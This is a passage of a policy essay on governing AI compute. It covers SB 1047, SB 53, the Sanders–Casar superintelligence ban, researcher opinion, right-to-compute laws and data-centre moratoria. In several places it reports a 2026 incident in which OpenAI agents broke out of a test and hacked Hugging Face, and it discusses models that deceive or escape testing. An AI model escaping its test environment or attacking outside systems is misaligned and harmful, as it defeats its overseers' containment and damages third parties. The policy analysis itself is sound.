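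This is the problem of breakout time, the time between a country deciding to build a superintelligence and succeeding. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because it would also end the useful work of existing AI, and because they trust monitoring to give enough warning. Half an hour is very little warning for a run just over the limit, although building a superintelligence would presumably take much longer.

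The draft offers some protection against a growing stockpile by letting the Executive Council limit chip production to replacements and modest expansion. Without such a limit, if the computing power sold each year kept growing 2.5-fold annually, as it has since 2024, it would increase almost a hundredfold in five years. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters first. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions to get its bomb, so a determined government might refuse to comply. The paper mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but the draft does not include them.

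If the halt collapsed after ten years, AI could therefore advance much faster than it would have over ten years of ordinary progress, leaving people less time to notice problems and adapt. The halt might still have been worthwhile if researchers had used the time to learn how to make AI safe, and the draft would let them study existing models and retrain them on a modest scale. If they had learned little, the world would face the same danger as before the halt, but with less warning because more chips would be available.

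Waiting to adopt a cap is also risky. The draft mainly restricts training because running existing models did not seem obviously dangerous in August 2025. By 2026, Yudkowsky was writing that Mythos, an Anthropic model, could find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. A cap on new training would not address a model that is already dangerous to run. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, governments would then also have to control how people use existing models, which would require much more intrusive monitoring than the draft describes.

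## How AI researchers received California's SB 1047 and the 2026 bill to ban superintelligence

In 2008, when no such proposal existed, Yudkowsky predicted that the entire AI community would fight any proposal to restrict supercomputers for AI research. Since 2024 researchers have had to take sides on several bills, beginning with California's SB 1047, which covered the largest training runs. They have disagreed with one another at least as sharply as with the legislators.

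### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million worth of computing power. According to ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*, no model had reached the cost threshold by July 2024, and Wiener told a hearing that he was aiming at very large models that would exist in the near future.

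At 40% utilisation, 8,000 H100s would take a year to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. That is about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. If the rent fell below about $1.40, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it. The cost condition therefore limited the bill to the richest developers even as chips got cheaper. Small firms had good reason to like this, but the law would in time have stopped covering models as capable as the ones Wiener was worried about.

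A developer above the threshold would have had to write a safety plan before training, protect the model against theft, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release it would have had to test whether the model could cause what the bill called critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued.

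Much of the case for testing was about biological weapons. According to Courthouse News, the biologist Kevin Esvelt argued that a pandemic virus would be much easier to use than anthrax because an attacker needs to infect only a handful of people. Not everyone in Esvelt's field thinks AI could help someone make such a virus. An adviser to one of the bill's sponsors said this uncertainty was itself a reason to require tests.

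SB 1047 did not limit who could own a supercomputer. An analysis for the California State Assembly stressed that the bill created no licensing regime and did not ban AI above a compute threshold. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill did place duties on cloud companies supplying computing power for covered models. These companies would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train such a model. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster, which would have given people without large machines access to them.

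The "only outlaws" objection barely applies to SB 1047, because a careful developer would have kept its whole cluster and paid for some tests. The bill is also a mild test of Yudkowsky's prediction, since researchers who fought even this bill would presumably fight a limit on machines harder.

### The researchers who opposed it

The most influential academic opponent was probably Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the modern boom in AI. In an August 2024 opinion article, she argued that the bill would hurt universities and small companies, although neither could afford a training run that the bill covered. She said they depend on models that large companies publish for anyone to download and modify, and that those companies might stop publishing if they could be held responsible for what strangers did with modified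 copies. Dozens of academics at Californian universities signed a letter with similar complaints.

This objection is serious, and the 10^26 threshold does not address it. Wiener's amendments addressed part of it by limiting the duty to shut a model down to copies under the developer's control. According to the Assembly analysis, the models that open-source programmers downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. But a company that had to rule out unreasonable risks before release would still have had more reason to keep its best model private, because it could not take back a file that thousands of people had copied. Supporters could reply that the company should test the model before release for the same reason.

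Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had invested in Li's start-up. This financial connection does not make her argument wrong, and she wrote in the same article that she was not against governing AI.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, objected more generally that lawmakers should regulate applications and leave the technology alone. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Nobody expects the motor's manufacturer to guarantee that it will never end up in a bomb. The comparison works well for misuse, but less well for a model that breaks out of its developer's test environment, because that model is dangerous before anyone has chosen an application for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to regulating research and development at all and considered the fear of human extinction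 an illusion.

The most thorough rejection of any such rule came a year earlier in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* by Togelius (2023), an AI researcher who works mainly on games. He argued that today's models rest on fairly simple mathematics that any computer can perform. If a law restricted one method, he expected researchers to reach the same ability by another, perhaps with many small models spread over many machines. An effective law would then have to cover whatever people compute on their own laptops and phones, which he called draconian and a nightmare. He wanted governments to treat the freedom to compute as part of free speech and to ban attempts to regulate large models. Some American states have since passed right-to-compute laws based on a similar idea.

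Togelius is right that a home computer can train some AI model, but that does not mean it can train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Togelius because no academic group or start-up can pay for frontier training. He says a threshold affects only five to ten of the world's largest companies, each once or twice a year, and leaves everyone else alone. But he concedes that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across scattered machines removed the need for huge data centres. The two mostly disagree about how long big machines will matter. Given the evidence about algorithmic progress, Belfield has the better argument for the next few years, but Togelius may have it later.

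OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI said the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill and then, after Wiener made many of them, told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, said California should probably pass the bill.

### The researchers who supported it

In August 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in favour of SB 1047, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Yann LeCun opposed the bill. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks.

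In September more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. Many worked for, or had left, companies that were lobbying him to veto it. Two former OpenAI researchers had argued that the public could not rely on voluntary disclosure, because a laboratory's staff are the first to know when it is doing something seriously unsafe and need protection if they report it.

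Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Before the vote, according to Fortune (2024), he had warned that overregulation could put California in a "perilous position". In his veto message, he objected to the bill's threshold, which limited it to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where a model was used and whether it handled sensitive data or critical decisions.

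Belfield gives the standard reply that regulating by ability would be more direct, but that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but developers know in advance how much they plan to use. Newsom's point is strongest for specialised biological models, and lawmakers can deal with those by giving them a lower threshold.

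### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a group to advise on how to regulate frontier models. The group's final report in June 2025 recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess them, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, largely on these recommendations. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

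SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP but also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning. Companies above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the law does not require audits, and the state cannot block a release on the grounds that its risk is unreasonable.

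The threshold that Newsom had criticised thus survived almost unchanged, while the duties attached to it became much lighter. This is good evidence that Li and part of the industry had objected to liability and control over releases, and could accept a law that singled out large training runs.

Other governments had chosen similar numbers.

| Rule | Training compute | H100s needed to finish in a year | Main duty | Status |
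|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | Report training plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | 800 | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents | In force |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | 8,000 | Test before release, withhold if the risk is unreasonable | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | In force |
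| S. 2938, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | Take part in federal testing before deployment | Not law |

The chip numbers assume 40% utilisation. The American executive order partly addressed Newsom's complaint by setting a second threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. A company above the European threshold can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

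S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the harshest American bill in the table. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists a minimum penalty of $1 million a day for deploying an untested model. The threshold could change if the Secretary of Energy proposed a new definition and Congress approved it, according to Congress Docket. Belfield expected governments to raise thresholds over time so that only a few systems were covered, although algorithmic progress is a reason to lower thresholds.

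All five rules are based on the number of operations in a training run, while a few proposals have used the capacity of the machine instead. S. 5616, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2024, defined a covered data centre by a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, the same figure the executive order had used for clusters that owners had to report. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that capacity takes about 100,000 chips, the size of Colossus when it opened.

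### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a far more drastic bill on 3 September 2026 and published it on 23 September. They cited, among other reasons, an incident that summer in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. They also argued, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Sanders' office, that they were only holding companies to their word, because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards.

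The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, defines this as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. Their 23 September release, preserved in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that exceeds people in most domains. The difference matters a lot in 2026 because someone could reasonably say that the best models already match people across a broad range of tasks, while far fewer would say that they exceed people in most domains.

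Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) adds that developers would need a federal charter and would have to give regulators access to their systems, staff and premises. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution.

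The ban depends on what a system can do, and neither the summary nor the release mentions a compute threshold or a limit on owning chips. This avoids Newsom's objection, since a small but dangerous model would be illegal too, and no regulator would have to keep adjusting a threshold. But a ban on abilities gives the new department little to look for in advance. Honest developers would submit their plans, but to find anyone else, the department would have to watch the large clusters. A ban on superintelligence would therefore probably need some form of compute monitoring to work.

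Six months earlier, Sanders had proposed restricting the machines themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the text of a bill that would halt the building or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Of these American bills, this one comes closest to what Yudkowsky discussed in 2008. It would also have made access uneven, because companies that already owned giant clusters could have kept using them while newcomers could not have built any.

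### Would the bill outlaw existing AI?

The libertarian magazine Reason made the most specific criticism of the superintelligence bill. Its article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points to a separate list of six "precursor" traits. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including for internal use. One is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

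The sponsors' release says that today's models can hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason argues that, if this is true, the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories use now. The magazine also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's part in the research. Whether this is a great acceleration is debatable, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The bill's criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

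The wording Reason quotes is hard to reconcile with Casar's statement to reporters that nobody was coming to take away ChatGPT. The sponsors could reply that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep its model afterward. But a ban on possession would apply to the model until then, and perhaps to anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits. Reason seems to be right about the drafting, though Congress could fix much of the problem by specifying how much automation counts. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI.

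ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, rejected the ban in principle (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, said that stopping advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs. Some safety advocates also had reservations. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

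Casar acknowledged another objection from people in the technology industry, who did not want a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. This is McGinnis's argument, and it applies better to this bill than to anything in California. The bill directs American diplomats to seek a worldwide ban, but the domestic pause would take effect even without one. Sanders compares the task to Reagan's arms treaties with Gorbachev, but those treaties bound both sides from the start.

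Even so, several people who build AI for a living endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, said that the most likely outcome of the present course was an existential catastrophe. These few endorsements don't show how many colleagues agree, but they would have surprised Yudkowsky in 2008.

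### What 1,171 employees asked for

A much larger group of employees had already asked for something weaker. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results, and that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone.

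The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a vice president at Google, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The text they signed asks for the means to slow down, in case that becomes necessary, but not for a pause, a licence or a limit on anyone's computers. Some would go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to slow down without waiting for the government.

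Company leaders' positions had changed a lot since 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports that he thought developers might have to slow down, as long as this did not feel like collusion or regulatory capture (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain). In a post quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Hit brakes, ban superintelligence*, Sanders also counted Musk among the supporters of a slower pace, but called their position only a start.

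Altman's proviso is fair. The leading companies would lose less from a coordinated slowdown than a newcomer would, because they would stay ahead during it. Their support is therefore weaker evidence of danger than support from employees who oppose their employer's position. It is also hard to infer a company's view from its staff's views. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment even though its chief AI scientist had signed.

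Chip sellers have different interests. Rules that require developers to test their models cost Nvidia almost nothing, but limits on chips directly reduce its sales. Nvidia attacked the AI Diffusion Rule as soon as the Biden administration issued it. If governments tried to cap clusters, the best-funded opposition would probably come from companies that sell or rent out chips, whatever AI researchers thought.

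### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys are a better guide to the views of the whole profession, but the ones below did not cover compute thresholds or training licences, and all of them predate the events of 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, spring 2023 | 51 of 92 invited experts (55%) | 98% wanted leading laboratories to assess risks before deployment |
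| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues (about 15%) | 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed, 38% faster |
| Pew Research Center, August to October 2024 | 1,013 US-based AI experts | 56% worried more that government would regulate too little than too much |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | 475, about two thirds of them academics | 70% opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it |

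AI Impacts is a research project that surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, and AAAI is the main American scientific society for AI. Together, the results suggest that most researchers accept safety checks and some regulation, that researchers are divided about speed, and that a large majority reject a halt. This fits the reception of the bills quite well. Researchers put up little resistance to SB 53, whose requirements were light, but were divided over SB 1047, which required more.

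The Schuett survey polled experts from laboratories, universities and civil society, but its organisers chose whom to invite, so the respondents may not be representative. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, and its result could be quite inaccurate if people who worry about AI were more or less likely to answer. The AAAI question asked about waiting for full control, which someone could oppose while still supporting a limit on the largest training runs.

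Pew also found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The loudest academic opponents of SB 1047 were therefore unusual among academics in trusting the industry, though someone can distrust companies and still dislike a particular bill.

### How much an open letter proves

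Politicians use open letters as if they were polls. The data-centre bill that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) published in March quotes both the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause and a later statement, backed by Hinton and Bengio, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Such a letter shows that its signatories accept the wording, but not how many people read it and refused to sign or never saw it. Organisers also choose wording that will attract signatures, which may be why more than a thousand employees signed a request for "tools" while only a handful are known to have endorsed a ban.

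In its draft treaty, Yudkowsky's institute put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 in 2025. If that number was right and every signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* belonged to this group, just under a quarter of the group signed. The real share is probably lower, because the companies have grown and not every signatory has a technical job. Still, a quarter would be a lot for a public statement about slowing down one's own industry.

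Yudkowsky's claim was about the entire AI community, so the letter from Hinton and Bengio is enough to show that he was wrong about SB 1047. His prediction could still turn out to be roughly right about the rule he had in mind. None of the state or federal rules that researchers have argued over most would have taken a large machine away from anyone. The 70% who opposed halting AGI research are the best available hint of how researchers would respond to a rule that did.

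## Right-to-compute laws: making the government justify a restriction

On 16 April 2025, Montana's governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first law of its kind in the United States. The act makes it harder for state and local governments to restrict computers by setting a legal test that restrictions must meet. The test resembles Yudkowsky's demand that whoever proposes a restriction should justify it.

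Its sponsor, the Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had won passage of a 2023 law protecting Bitcoin miners. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* traces the movement to earlier campaigns for access to cryptography. It also quotes Keith Ammon, who introduced a similar measure in New Hampshire, comparing the right to compute with press freedom and the Second Amendment. The "only outlaws" slogan also began in the gun rights debate.

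### What the Montana act requires

A government in Montana may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Lawyers call this standard strict scrutiny. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), it puts the burden of proof on the government, and courts generally reserve it for fundamental rights such as free speech. *The Right to Compute*, an essay in favour of the act, explains that a judge will, by contrast, uphold an ordinary economic rule for any conceivable reason, even one the legislature never gave.

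The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its open-ended list gives four examples: requiring a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure, dealing with fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data centres. The bill as introduced in the Montana Legislature accepted only interests in "public health or safety". Legislators removed that phrase before passage, so a government can also rely on other weighty interests, but the Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank in Michigan, still quotes the phrase as law.

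The act's definition of a computational resource covers almost anything that handles information, whether digital or analogue. Its examples include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and cryptography. An AI supercomputer certainly qualifies. The act has no size threshold, so it protects the owner of 100,000 chips in the same way as the owner of a laptop.

The act binds the state, its counties, cities and towns, and every branch and agency of their governments. It applies to permits, tests and conditions as well as bans. It does not bind private companies, so a cloud provider can still turn a customer away.

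The legislature is one of those branches, but it could later repeal the act or write an exception into a new law. Perhaps for this reason, the legislature declared in the act's findings that the property and free-expression clauses of Montana's constitution already "embody" a right to own and use computers. If the state's courts agreed, the right would bind legislators too, but a finding in a statute cannot amend a constitution. The act therefore constrains agencies and local governments much more reliably than it does the legislature.

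The act also places one duty on people who deploy AI. They must write a reasonable risk management policy, taking account of a recognised standard, if their system helps control critical infrastructure and plays a substantial part in "a consequential decision". Montana law lists 22 kinds of critical infrastructure, including power plants and water systems. The act doesn't define a consequential decision, and it lets the deployer write the policy after the system is running. The original bill would also have required a way to cut off the AI and return control to people. Legislators dropped that requirement, but the Mackinac Center and *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute* (Zhukova, 2025) both describe it as part of the law.

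Zhukova is right that the act contains no penalties and creates no body to enforce it. If a county restricted someone's computers, that person would presumably ask a court to strike down the restriction. The infrastructure duty is harder to enforce, because the act specifies no consequence for a power company that never writes a policy.

### The model act and the bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is a conservative organisation that drafts bills for state legislators to copy. Its *Right to Compute Act* closely follows Montana's but leaves out the infrastructure duty. The act still lists making AI-controlled facilities write a risk policy as a compelling interest, which suggests that ALEC adapted its text from Montana's. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) reports that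 ALEC promoted the act in March 2026 as one of seven model policies.

No other state appears to have passed a law as broad as Montana's. A narrower Arizona law, passed in 2025, stops local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home. New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. A New Hampshire House committee backed a right-to-compute bill by 15 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute*, and the full House passed it in March 2026. But the bill went to further study after reaching the Senate, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. An earlier proposal to put the right into New Hampshire's constitution, which would have bound the legislature too, did not pass the House.

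An Ohio House committee approved a right-to-compute bill with amendments in June 2026, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* showed no vote by the full House as of August. The committee's version, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, would bind state agencies and local governments but explicitly exempt the legislature. The legislature could therefore still cap AI clusters, but the bill would make it very hard for a city to do so.

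South Carolina's bill had three sponsors and was still in committee in June 2026, five months after its introduction. In February, 21 members of the same chamber sponsored the *Data Center Moratorium* (South Carolina General Assembly, 2026).

### Innovation, property and speech

Supporters of right-to-compute laws see computers as property and as tools for expression, so they think the government needs a strong reason to limit owning or using them. They also fear that rules will slow innovation. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) argues that broad AI regulation raises costs and widens the gap between people who have advanced tools and people who don't.

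In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault argue that governments should punish harmful conduct rather than restrict computing capacity. One infringement they describe is requiring a family to get special approval to run a powerful AI system at home, and they call California's SB 1047 a step in that direction. Only an exceptionally rich family could have spent enough to reach the bill's cost threshold. Barkley and Chinault accept that the bill was aimed at the largest developers, but they worry about the precedent. Their worry is reasonable because better algorithms give regulators a reason to keep lowering a compute threshold.

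Right-to-compute laws favor punishing harmful conduct, which works well for fraud because a court can punish the fraudster afterwards and the victims may recover their money. This approach works much worse for a disaster that leaves no one to compensate.

Critics doubt that ordinary computer users are the main beneficiaries. The Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state laws that override local ones, counted 12 bills in nine states that would limit local regulation of AI. In Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), the group's legal co-lead, Leslie Zellers, said that nobody has an absolute right to do anything, and gave indoor smoking bans as a comparison. She suspects that technology companies want to build data centres and sell their products without limits. Large companies have the most to gain from the Montana act, because they own the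 machines that a safety rule would most likely restrict.

### How a cap on large clusters might fare in court

Suppose a Montana agency requires a licence to link more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, to reduce the chance that someone builds an AI nobody can control. A company that wants a larger cluster sues. A real court might reason differently from the analysis that follows.

The agency might first argue that the act doesn't apply. The act protects computing "for lawful purposes", and the agency could claim that an unlicensed cluster has no lawful purpose. A court would probably reject this, because the same claim would exempt any ban from the test. A better argument is that the act refers to "citizens' fundamental rights", which may not include the rights of a company from another state. It is also unclear whether every restriction on a computer infringes those rights. Critics expect this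 kind of vagueness to cause long lawsuits.

If the act applies, the agency should have little trouble showing a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. Showing that the cap is necessary would be much harder. A court would want evidence that clusters above 10,000 chips can produce a danger that smaller ones can't, similar to what GAO asked for in 2000 to justify the federal government's computer export limits. The agency could offer scaling laws, tests of existing models and expert testimony, but none of these would show that 10,000 is the right number.

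An even bigger problem is that the company could build its cluster in Wyoming. In the earlier example of 20 developers, the total risk was 18.2%. If Montana's cap made one of them give up, the risk would fall to 17.4%. If that developer moved instead, the risk would stay at 18.2%, even for Montanans. The agency would have to show that the cap would make developers give up or become safer, and a single state could rarely show that.

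The court would also compare the cap with milder measures:

| Measure | What it would leave the owner free to do | Why the agency might call it inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Register large clusters | Build and use any cluster | Shows where the machines are but not what they are doing |
| Report large training runs and safety incidents | Train any model | An incident report may come too late |
| Require outside tests before release | Train any model and release it if it passes | A model might escape during training or testing |
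| License only the largest training runs | Own any cluster and use it for other work | Inspectors would have to tell training from other work |

A cap on ownership would probably damage the agency's case the most, because it would also stop a company from using 20,000 chips to forecast the weather or run finished models, and neither creates the danger the agency has described. Registration would be far easier to defend, though it would also have to pass the test if it counted as a restriction.

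It is harder to predict how the court would treat a catastrophe that has never happened. The word "demonstrably" favours the company. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* praises the standard for keeping governments focused on "tangible, evidence-based threats". If a court required the harm to have already occurred, no government could act to prevent a disaster that people can't recover from. But the act treats a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure as a compelling interest without citing any past accident, and it allows governments to "prevent" nuisances. An agency could use both points to argue that a well-supported forecast is enough. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 would help the agency show that loss of control is more than speculation.

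Judges applying strict scrutiny have no obvious way to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. They have to decide whether a state's compute cap is necessary, and may find it hard to conclude that it is when the risk is 1%, even if the expected number of deaths is very large. The cap would most likely fail anyway, because one state can't deliver the promised benefit and milder rules are available. A duty to report large training runs would have a good chance of surviving.

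### Why federal rules are out of reach

A nationwide cap would not have the Wyoming problem, and Montana's act could not stop it. The act defines a government entity as a unit of state or local government and expressly leaves federal law in place. Even without that provision, the US Constitution would make valid federal law supreme over the act. Chip export controls therefore apply to sellers in Montana as they do elsewhere. A federal licence for training large models or the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence would apply there too.

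Only a right in the federal Constitution could restrain Congress. *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, outlines an argument for one. Since people use generative AI to produce text, pictures, music and video, a government cap on AI computation might limit what they can express. Even if judges accepted that argument, they might uphold a cap on very large clusters, because it would apply regardless of what the owner wanted to express and would not restrict anyone else's computers.

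### State limits on data centres

Meanwhile, states have begun to restrict large computing sites for reasons that have little to do with dangerous AI. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026), who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group, counted almost 400 new data-centre bills in a year across the states and Congress. About 90% of the bills in the 2026 legislatures tried to address or investigate problems that data centres cause. By the end of July, states had adopted 47 measures, 16 of which imposed new regulations. The state bills focused on practical matters such as electricity and water, and Bernard found almost no concern about AI itself in them.

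New York went furthest. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide pause, which lasts a year and applies to data centres that can draw at least 50 megawatts, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes her concerns about utility bills, water and noise. The legislature had approved a stricter moratorium, which she had neither signed nor vetoed by 23 November. At least 15 other states were considering a pause or ban in October, but Maine's governor had vetoed one in April.

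A pause designed for these purposes is a poor AI safety rule. At Colossus's power use per chip, a site just under New York's limit could run about 36,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, in less than three months. A developer could also build a larger site in another state, which would spare New Yorkers the noise but wouldn't protect them from an AI that escaped control.

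Developers can challenge such pauses without a right to compute. Hill County in Texas repealed its moratorium after a federal lawsuit, as K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) reports. Developers in Montana can also invoke the act, and a local pause there may give courts a chance to interpret it. In July 2026, Missoula County's commissioners voted unanimously to stop data-centre construction for a year after a company proposed a site of up to 29 megawatts at an old mill. Drew (2026), in *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*, lists the county's grounds as noise, heat, air quality, water and energy use.

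The county could point out that the act lists preventing data-centre nuisances as a compelling interest. A developer could reply that noise limits and water permits would prevent those nuisances without a complete halt. There may never be a lawsuit, because the owner of the mill site withdrew from the project that week and the pause lasts only a year. Commissioner Josh Slotnick was more worried about the legislature, which was due to meet within months and had, he said, "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done".

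## Universities and excluded countries: who loses when access is uneven

Right-to-compute laws are most useful to people who can already afford a lot of computing power. At the price of the hardware in Colossus, a cluster of 400 H100s would cost about $14 million, far more than most university departments can spend. Access to computing power is therefore very uneven even where no government restricts it. A restriction harms universities and poorer countries only to the extent that it makes access more uneven.

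### The compute divide came before the rules

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used the term "compute divide" for the gap between large companies and ordinary universities, and tried to measure its effect on research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. Deep learning suddenly became popular after a program that used it, trained on GPUs, won an ImageNet contest in 2012. This affected AI conferences much more than those in fields such as software engineering, so they used the other fields to estimate how many AI papers each group would have published without deep learning.

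By this comparison, large technology firms published 44 extra papers a year at each AI conference, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 extra. Universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked between 301 and 500 published five fewer. The study's evidence that deep learning favoured rich institutions is stronger than its evidence about why. Its analysis of the papers' wording suggests that computing power was part of the reason, but the firms also had private datasets and paid much higher salaries. Large firms hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count cited by Ahmed and Wahed. Cheaper computing might have persuaded some of them to stay, but probably not all.

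In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) identified the quarter of 650 notable models that had used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies made 16 on their own and universities made one. The largest language-type model from an academic team, a protein model, used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industrial model, even though the team had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

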